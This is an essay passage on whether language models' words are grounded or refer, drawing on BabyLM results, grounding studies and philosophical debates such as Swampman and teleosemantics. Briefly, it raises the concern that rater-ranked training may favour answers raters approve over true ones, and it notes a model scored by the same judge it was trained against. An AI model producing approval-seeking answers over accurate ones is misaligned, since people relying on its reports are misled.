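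### Pictures and feedback in the BabyLM Challenge

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later round of the BabyLM competition. The main tracks kept the earlier limits of 10 million and 100 million words of text. Another track let entrants add images to a 100-million-word budget, and the organizers supplied a dataset in which half the words came with images. A new interaction track let a larger model respond to what the entrant's model wrote. Entrants with 100 million words could train on them only about ten times, because no child hears the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times.

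Neither pictures nor interaction gave models a clear advantage. No entry beat the organizers' own picture-trained models in 2024, and such models were still difficult to train in 2025. Some interaction entries beat the baseline for their track, but scores were generally higher in the track with 100 million words of plain text. The most effective entries changed the design of the network or what it was trained to do. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that models trained with pictures did worse than text-only models on tests of language alone, and tested blending the two kinds of model to reduce this loss in performance. However, most of the competition's tests used only language, so they would hardly show whether pictures had connected a model's words with things.

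Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024) trained models on datasets of different sizes, with and without images, and tested them on aspects of word meaning, such as which words are similar and what features the things they refer to have. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the models had little text. Even then, the benefit sometimes disappeared if a model could also make good use of the surrounding words. Blind children may be a human parallel, since they are slower to say visual words but learn a lot about them from other people's speech.

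Models can also learn something about verbs without pictures. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on speech to children, adult conversation or written English. A model passed a test item if it gave a real sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the wrong verb, such as "try" instead of "sit" in a sentence about a stool. For models trained on speech to children, shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered scores more than replacing the nouns and adjectives around the verb. This fits Gleitman's view that sentence structure helps children learn verbs. Shuffling did less harm to models trained on either kind of speech than to those trained on writing, so the advantage was not unique to speech to children. A model that passes this test may still be unable to recognize someone sitting.

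Mayer Martins and colleagues, whose entry was among the winners, used interaction to improve a model's storytelling. The model wrote 331,200 short stories, each from the same fairy-tale opening. A larger model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity, and training made high-scoring stories more likely. A model that had processed 90 million words of text and then received feedback involving 1 million words of input told better stories than one that had processed 500 million words and received no feedback.

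This result is less impressive than it sounds. The smaller model was trained to raise its scores from the same larger model that judged the improvement. The figure of 1 million words also leaves out the stories, which could have come to 33 million words and word fragments. Most other abilities hardly changed. The biggest gain among them was in tracking which objects were in which box, where the most heavily trained model rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

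The scores also differed from a parent's feedback because they depended only on the text of the story, so they could not connect any of its words with the world. When a child says "ball", by contrast, her father's reaction depends on whether there is a ball. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development is enough.

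In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. BabyLM also dropped the separate tracks for pictures and interaction, so entries that use them now compete directly with models trained only on text.

### Sensory and motor knowledge in text

A fluent model can still represent some aspects of things better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by several large language models. Some ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had little to do with the senses. Others concerned how strongly people experience a thing through senses such as sight, touch and smell, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or feet.

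The models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. One would expect this pattern if text omits much of what readers already know from experience. People write more often about whether they enjoyed a dance than about which muscles they used, and they seldom mention that an elephant is grey.

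The study only partly supports Harnad's view that text is a poor substitute for acting on things. A rating measures knowledge of what an experience is like for people, and a model could rate "kick" perfectly without being able to kick anything or recognize a kick. Images also improved the models' agreement with people's ratings, but a different test would be needed to show that the models' words had become connected to things.

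### How a network links a scene to a word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for such a connection inside networks as they learned. They used transcripts of conversations with children that included notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. Each word had two codes, or tokens, one for when it appeared in a note about the scene and one for when somebody said it. At first, the two tokens for "book" were as different to the network as "book" and "dog", and it had to learn that they went together.

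After training, Wu and colleagues gave the network a scene in which a child asked for a new book, followed by the words "I love this", and measured how well it predicted the spoken word "book". Then they replaced the book in the scene with something else, such as a toy. They measured the network's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a word:

gain = surprisal of "book" after the wrong scene − surprisal of "book" after the right scene

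If the network gives "book" a probability of 8 percent after the right scene and 1 percent after the wrong one, the surprisals are 3.64 and 6.64 bits. The right scene therefore lowers the surprisal by 3 bits. Wu and colleagues averaged such differences over 100 nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and a wrong scene for each of the other 99 nouns.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in another recent type of network. It hardly grew in an older type that compresses all earlier text into one running summary. Early in training, a word's gain depended largely on how often its two tokens had occurred near each other. Later, this frequency mattered less but the gain kept growing, so the networks were doing more than counting which tokens occurred together.

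Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, which are components that let a network draw on particular earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the "book" in the scene to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. Switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, so the typical probability of the right word fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of other heads made no difference, which indicates that the network relied on this link in particular.

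Whether the link is grounding depends on what the word is linked to. In this version, it is linked to another word, which a transcriber typed after observing the scene. Researchers could exchange the codes for all the scene tokens, so that the code for a book stood for a dog and so on, and a new network would learn just as well. The network has two vocabularies and a way to get from one to the other, like Harnad's learner with a second dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can be seen as a study of symbol binding, or how a model connects symbols with each other.

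Wu and colleagues also ran a version with photographs, which is arguably closer to grounding. A vision network that had learned only from images turned each photograph into numbers, and the language network learned from conversations about the photographs. To make the wrong scene, they used software to paint over the object. The right photograph again made the word easier to predict, though the effect was smaller, and switching off the heads that linked the object to the word again did more harm than switching off other heads. Here the link depends on what books look like, as it did in the networks trained on children's recordings, but the network never had to do anything with a book.

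### Models that see, hear and act

Developers now train leading models on images and sound as well as text, and partly by having them act in software environments. For example, a model may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, receiving a reward if the program works.

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover such models, because they limited it to learning from form and allowed that other kinds of data could make meaning learnable. Piantadosi and Hill suggested in 2022 that perception and action like ours might lead to the richest understanding of language in machines, so they would also welcome the change, though they would describe it as adding to meaning that was already there.

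Acting in software helps most with grounding a small group of words, such as "file". A model can find and change a real file, and if it deletes the wrong one, it can check the folder and find the file gone. These consequences don't depend on anyone's description of them. The model's word "file" is arguably better connected to the world than the colour words of Steels's robots, which mattered only in a guessing game. But words like "file" could not replace Harnad's basic set of about a thousand words, since nobody can define "milk" or "nose" in terms of files and folders.

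Images could help with those words if the models use the images. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models on images and text that disagreed. An ideal observer weights each source by its reliability, so it relies less on an image as the image becomes less clear. The models also relied less on unclear images, but they adjusted only 11 to 82 percent as much as the ideal observer, and many of their answers copied the text. Xie and Alanwar also cite research in which models that process sound answered questions about a voice from the transcript.

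Their tests of robot control programs show how easily such a shortcut can go unnoticed. When only the instruction indicated what to do in a scene, one program carried out the instructed task in 97 percent of trials. The same type of program, trained on scenes where the layout always indicated the task, never carried out a changed instruction in those scenes. It could select the task from the layout without using the words. Anyone who tested it only with the usual pairs of layouts and instructions would have concluded that it understood the instructions. When another program was given changed instructions in these scenes, it followed them in 28 percent of trials and completed neither the instructed task nor the usual one in 42 percent.

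Searle's objection that sensors only supply more symbols applies to the new models as much as to the old ones. Most of the new models also fail Harnad's requirement of action, since they can name the objects in an image but can't handle them. The requirement is reasonable for a word like "spoon", but it doesn't support his claim in *Language Writ Large* that a model lacks grounding completely. On his own account, learners connect their first words to the world one category at a time. A model that could reliably find and handle a few dozen kinds of things would therefore have a few dozen grounded words, even if it had learned every other word from text.

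## Whether a speaker's history matters to what its words mean

Harnad's test for grounding concerns what a speaker can do now. A toddler and a robot that fetch the ball when asked both pass it, however they acquired the ability. An exact duplicate of an adult speaker, created a minute ago, would pass it for thousands of words. Philosophers disagree about whether passing would be enough for the duplicate's words to have meaning. The disagreement matters for machines because they acquire words very differently from children.

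### Davidson's Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

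Davidson denied that Swampman's words mean anything. Swampman can't recognize friends he has never met or remember a house he has never entered. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it by dealing with houses or in any other way. Davidson also denied that Swampman has thoughts, but wrote in a footnote that to have them, Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history with the things he seems to talk about.

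Davidson was building on Putnam's story about Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could be alike inside and still refer to different liquids by "water", because each learned the word from a different liquid. If so, a speaker's past can affect what her words refer to without leaving any trace in her. But this shows only that history can decide between two referents, and Davidson needs the stronger claim that a word with no history has no referent.

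Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, distinguishes the personal history that concerned Davidson from the evolutionary history that she thinks a speaker also needs. Her theory, teleosemantics, requires a history of selection, and Swampman's organs were not selected for anything. On her view, thinking is no more his brain's function than any other use it could be put to. Without a function, his brain can't work correctly or incorrectly, so she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely. Living longer would help him less on her view than on Davidson's, because he would have no evolved mechanisms for learning.

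### The objection to historical theories

Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd. For *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the philosopher Dan Ryder informally surveyed colleagues who, like him, hoped to explain meaning in scientific terms. Swampman was the most important reason they gave for rejecting teleosemantics.

The objection allows that Swampman can be wrong about some things. When he says "This is my house", he is wrong at best, since the house is Davidson's. Ordinary remarks are harder for Davidson and Millikan to account for. He might say "There's a cup on the table" while looking at a cup and reaching for it. By Harnad's test the word "cup" is grounded, but Davidson and Millikan have to say that the remark isn't true.

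Consciousness makes teleosemantics harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that a person's experience depends only on the present state of the body. If they are right, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which looks like a mental state about something. Some defenders of teleosemantics respond by denying that Swampman is conscious.

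Others argue that the appearance of purpose is misleading. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to produce a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so people would be wrong to call it broken, though they would be tempted to. Dretske thought people make the same mistake when they credit Swampman with thoughts.

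Defenders can also reply by comparing meaning with water. The liquid on Twin Earth looks like water but isn't, because chemical composition is what makes something water. Likewise, if human thoughts are about things because of a history of selection, Swampman's states only resemble such thoughts. This reply is fair, but defenders who use it can't also cite their own intuitions about Swampman as evidence. They have to show that history explains ordinary cases, such as why an infant vervet's eagle alarm at a pigeon is false, better than rival theories do.

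Some philosophers take a middle position. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of teleosemantics that avoids the objection by dropping the requirement of an actual past. On this version, Swampman's thoughts have meaning from the start because they are well explained as aiming to match the world, much as a grandmaster's moves are well explained by the desire to win.

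### Four answers about machines

A language model has a past but no childhood or evolutionary history, so whether its words mean anything depends on which kind of past matters, if any. The table applies four answers to a toddler who has learned "cat", Swampman on his first day, a parrot that repeats "There's a cat" whether or not one is there, and a chatbot trained on text. Defenders of these answers haven't discussed every case, so some verdicts are inferred from their views.

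| What gives a word meaning | Toddler | Swampman | Parrot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community whose words refer | Yes | Not at first | Doubtful | Yes, if it belongs to the community |
| Selection or training for tracking the world | Yes | Not at first | No | Yes, where training rewarded accuracy |
| Shared activity of vulnerable bodies | Yes | Unclear at first | Only in part | No |
| Present abilities | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the abilities required |

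### Reference inherited from a community

Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare the ants with Luke, a logic student who sends a friend the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and it contained this mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel.

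Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke described this as a chain that begins when somebody names a thing and continues as speakers pass the name on. A model trained on Luke's sentence also gets the name through this chain. Bender and Koller assume in their octopus argument that text supplies only form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that these forms have a history of referring to things. That history can determine what a word refers to even if its user knows nothing about it.

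They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. In their view, whether the words refer depends mainly on whether the model belongs to a speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. They also leave open whether the model itself, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, likewise apply Kripke's approach to AI, but argue that philosophers must first remove a bias towards humans from existing theories.

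Models might be excluded from the speech community because they may not intend to refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this requirement can't be very strict, since a toddler who says "Grandma" has never thought about reference or speech communities. They argue that a speaker must, at most, implicitly intend to use the word as others do, and they leave open whether a model can. Xie and Alanwar consider models already part of the human speech community. They cite research finding that words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. But this influence doesn't show that models are speakers, since a popular song can also change how people talk.

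Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. They expect most people would accept that he refers to Peano despite his isolation. The example shows that a speaker may not need to see or touch things, but Izzy also has a human brain, a wish to get out and people who answer him. Any of these might explain why people are more willing to accept that he refers to Peano than that a chatbot does.

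Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a community can't supply everything that determines what a speaker's words mean. The history of English gives "bat" two meanings, for example. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone around her thinks she means the cricket bat, so what "bat" meant on that occasion depended on her intention.

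In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model wrote this without intending one reading, nothing would determine what the text meant. They extend the argument to words that seem unambiguous, because any string of letters could have meant something else and a speaker's intention helps to settle which conventions apply. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. They conclude that all of a model's outputs are meaningless, though people can still learn truths from them.

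A defender of inherited reference can answer that a model's internal state often does select one meaning. If the model continues the sentence about the bat with "and is flapping its wings", that state has presumably favoured the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the attitudes needed to give their words meaning, so the dispute is whether a state that performs part of an intention's function counts as an intention. Their examples are also more convincing about ambiguous sentences than about "Peano", because the community's use of the name mostly settles whom it refers to.

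The parrot is a problem for the view that words inherit their reference from earlier speakers. It picked up "cat" from people who were talking about cats, so if history were enough, its squawk would refer to cats. Perhaps it does, in the thin sense in which a name in an old newspaper refers, but few people would say that the parrot had told them anything. Requiring an intention to follow the community's usage would exclude the parrot, and might also exclude the chatbot. Swampman poses the opposite problem. On this view, when he says "Peano" on his first day, he refers to nobody, even if he can explain Peano's work in detail, while Luke refers to Peano after reading one false sentence.

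On this account, a speaker's words can have meaning even if the speaker learned them in an entirely different way from humans, as long as others in the community have connected those words to the world. Human acquisition remains the benchmark for the community as a whole, but not for each member.

### Training as a source of function

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a model's own history a larger role. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a selection process must have given it the function of doing so.

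They think text can satisfy the condition about information, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still think about it.

Selection is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The model gives several answers to a question, people rank them by standards that include truthfulness, and a second program learns to predict the rankings. Training then makes highly ranked answers more likely. They argue that if an internal state survives this process because the information it carries helps the model answer truthfully, it has acquired the function of tracking the part of the world that information is about. On this view, a false answer is an error in the same sense as a vervet's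 false alarm.

Prediction alone may be enough in a restricted domain, though the argument for this is more tentative. Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the network developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation affected its behaviour. The alteration matters because, according to the same overview, researchers may be able to read information out of a network that the network doesn't use.

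In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine recording everything that millions of people sense and do throughout their lives and training a network to predict what comes next. The network's words would be closely tied to sights, sounds and movements, but prediction alone would not ensure that the words referred to anything. For a similar reason, they deny that words refer in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, because this training gives it no evident function beyond the matching. Their conclusion is hard to accept, because the networks trained on children's recordings learned by a similar method and could pick out new photographs of balls, which a text-only chatbot can't do.

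Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved. The appeal to human rankings also faces a difficulty like the one for alarm calls. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so training may select states for producing what raters will approve rather than for tracking the facts, and the two differ whenever the raters are wrong. This objection applies less to training that rewards a program for running correctly, because the computer determines whether it runs, but people still choose the reward.

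In their 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that robot models have changed since the paper's first version, and that training in some recent ones preserves internal states because they help the robot choose successful actions. They still maintain that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They also raise the possibility that models' states have content that doesn't match human concepts, since models' training is so unlike human learning. A model's "cat" might then track something useful for predicting text or earning rewards that only roughly corresponds to cats.

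One reader of the post pointed out that engineers also tune simple machine controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a device has a little content, because they don't claim that content requires a mind or that models understand anything. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker than the claim that a chatbot knows what "cat" means.

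If the parrot repeats "There's a cat" because its owner laughs, the phrase has been useful for getting attention, not for tracking cats. But when the psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name objects and colours, the rewards for correct names could have given his words the function of tracking those things. Swampman's words have no function at first, but on many versions of the theory they could acquire one through learning.

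A machine version of Swampman is at least as troubling. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the exact numbers that make up a trained chatbot. The copy would respond to every test just as the original does, but on this account its states would have no content. Someone who accepts the account must say that researchers can't establish whether a system's words refer by examining the system alone, because they also need to know where it came from.

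The human route to grounded meaning is then one of several. A machine could get from training what a child gets from evolution and learning, provided that the training favours internal states because they track the world. Researchers comparing the two would need to ask what each process rewarded, as well as whether the learner had eyes or hands.

### Language as something living bodies do together

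In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann reject the idea that a model could extract a language from data. They take an enactive approach, which treats thinking as something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings. On this approach, language is also an activity, and a recording of it leaves out much of what people were doing. A transcript of an apology, for example, doesn't include the broken friendship the apology was meant to repair.

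Birhane and McGann list three features of this activity that they find missing from language models. Embodiment means that speakers communicate with their whole bodies, through gesture, tone and timing. Participation means that they shape a conversation together and can't fully control where it goes. Precariousness means that they risk losing face, relationships, a livelihood or even their lives. One of their examples is "algospeak", coded expressions that people use to avoid automatic moderation online, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invent and replace these expressions because they have something to lose if they are silenced or removed.

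A child fits this description well. Long before she can say "milk", she depends on other people for it and exchanges looks and sounds with them. Swampman has a living body and could be hurt or embarrassed on his first day, but he has never taken part in anything with anyone. Whether his first "hello" is already language depends on how much shared history language requires, which Birhane and McGann's three features don't specify.

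The parrot is alive, vulnerable and often attached to its owner, so it has more of what Birhane and McGann consider essential than a chatbot does. Ranking the parrot above the chatbot is reasonable for "hello", which may be a real part of the bird's relationship with its owner, but much less plausible for "mortgage". A chatbot can explain what happens when someone stops paying a mortgage, and the explanation is no less accurate because the chatbot has no home to lose.

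Much of the disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is about questions other than whether a model's words refer. Birhane and McGann argue that models aren't linguistic agents as people are. That could be true even if a model's words refer as Luke's do. To rule out reference, they would need to show that it depends on having something at stake. This is hard to show for words such as "seven", because a speaker's vulnerability seems to make no difference to which number she is talking about. They could answer that people developed number words only because counting mattered in their lives. That may be true of the community that invented the words, but it doesn't follow that counting must matter to everyone who uses them later.

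Of the four answers, this one comes closest to requiring the human route. A machine with a camera and a robot arm would still need a life that could go well or badly. But this answer requires a living, social body, not specifically a human childhood, so other animals could in principle meet the requirement.

### Present abilities

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it leads a person to think and do. On this view, Swampman has the concept of a cat if he distinguishes cats from dogs, expects cats to scratch and calls for one by name, regardless of how he came into existence. Most people find this answer natural.

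Functionalists differ about which abilities count toward meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning lies mainly in the relations between concepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* places this view among theories that explain meaning by what is inside a system. On this view, a text-only chatbot could mean a good deal by "cat". Other functionalists also count a speaker's links with things in the world, such as recognizing and fetching them. By their standard, the chatbot has only part of what a toddler has, though it may know far more facts about cats.

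People also differ in how they relate concepts to one another. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. If meaning consisted only of these relations, two people arguing about penguins might often be talking about different things. It is easier to explain how they can disagree about the same animals if they share a history of the word or an ability to point out the birds.

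Millikan argues that even abilities directed at the outside world can't determine what Swampman's words refer to. If he greets Davidson's wife by name and later greets her sister Elise by the same name, calling the second greeting a mistake presupposes that the name refers to the wife. Counting his actual greetings won't establish this, because he might meet Elise more often.

A functionalist could consider what Swampman would do in other circumstances, but then has to say which circumstances count. Swampman would not recognize the wife in a perfect disguise, and he would call a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland a rabbit. If such situations count, his words seem to refer to the wrong things. Counting only normal conditions would exclude these cases, but what is normal for one person's use of a word depends on the conditions in which she learned it, and Swampman has never learned anything. Millikan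 concludes that functionalists rely on history without noticing.

Her argument is most convincing for names. Nothing in Swampman's present abilities connects him with Davidson's wife rather than with an exact double in Australia. The functionalist has a better reply for "cup", because Swampman would usually stop calling something a cup if he looked more closely and found a painted cardboard shape. His corrections distinguish many mistakes from correct uses without appeal to the past. He wouldn't detect a perfect imitation, but historical theories also leave some meanings unsettled, such as whether a signal means "eagle" or "danger from above".

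A functionalist could therefore accept that history or present surroundings help determine which person or liquid a word refers to, while still holding that abilities determine whether the speaker understands it. This would explain why Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him. But the functionalist would have to give up the claim that present abilities determine everything about meaning.

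Functionalists can still treat history as evidence. Learning that a parrot picked up "There's a cat" by copying, for example, gives someone good reason to expect that it can't answer a question about cats. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using a model's history to deny that it has a mind. One is to argue that training already explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose a mental capacity behind it. The other is to argue that a mental capacity requires a kind of history the model lacks. Functionalists can accept the first kind of argument when testing shows that the explanation is complete, but they reject the second kind for both Swampman and machines.

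The parrot is an easy case for functionalists because it can do almost nothing with its phrase, but the chatbot is harder. Over a text link, a good chatbot and Swampman might give equally sensible answers about cats, so functionalists have to decide whether recognizing a cat is part of understanding the word "cat" or a separate skill. If recognition is part of understanding, a blind person who can recognize a cat by touch still meets the requirement, but someone who has only read about pangolins doesn't fully understand "pangolin". If it is a separate skill, text-only models may already understand many words.

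If a speaker's history doesn't matter to what its words mean, human acquisition is only evidence about which abilities matter and how they can develop. For example, Baldwin's experiments show that toddlers can use a speaker's attention to work out what she is naming, and a machine might need the same ability in conversation. The machine could have that ability whether it came from a parent, from training or by chance.
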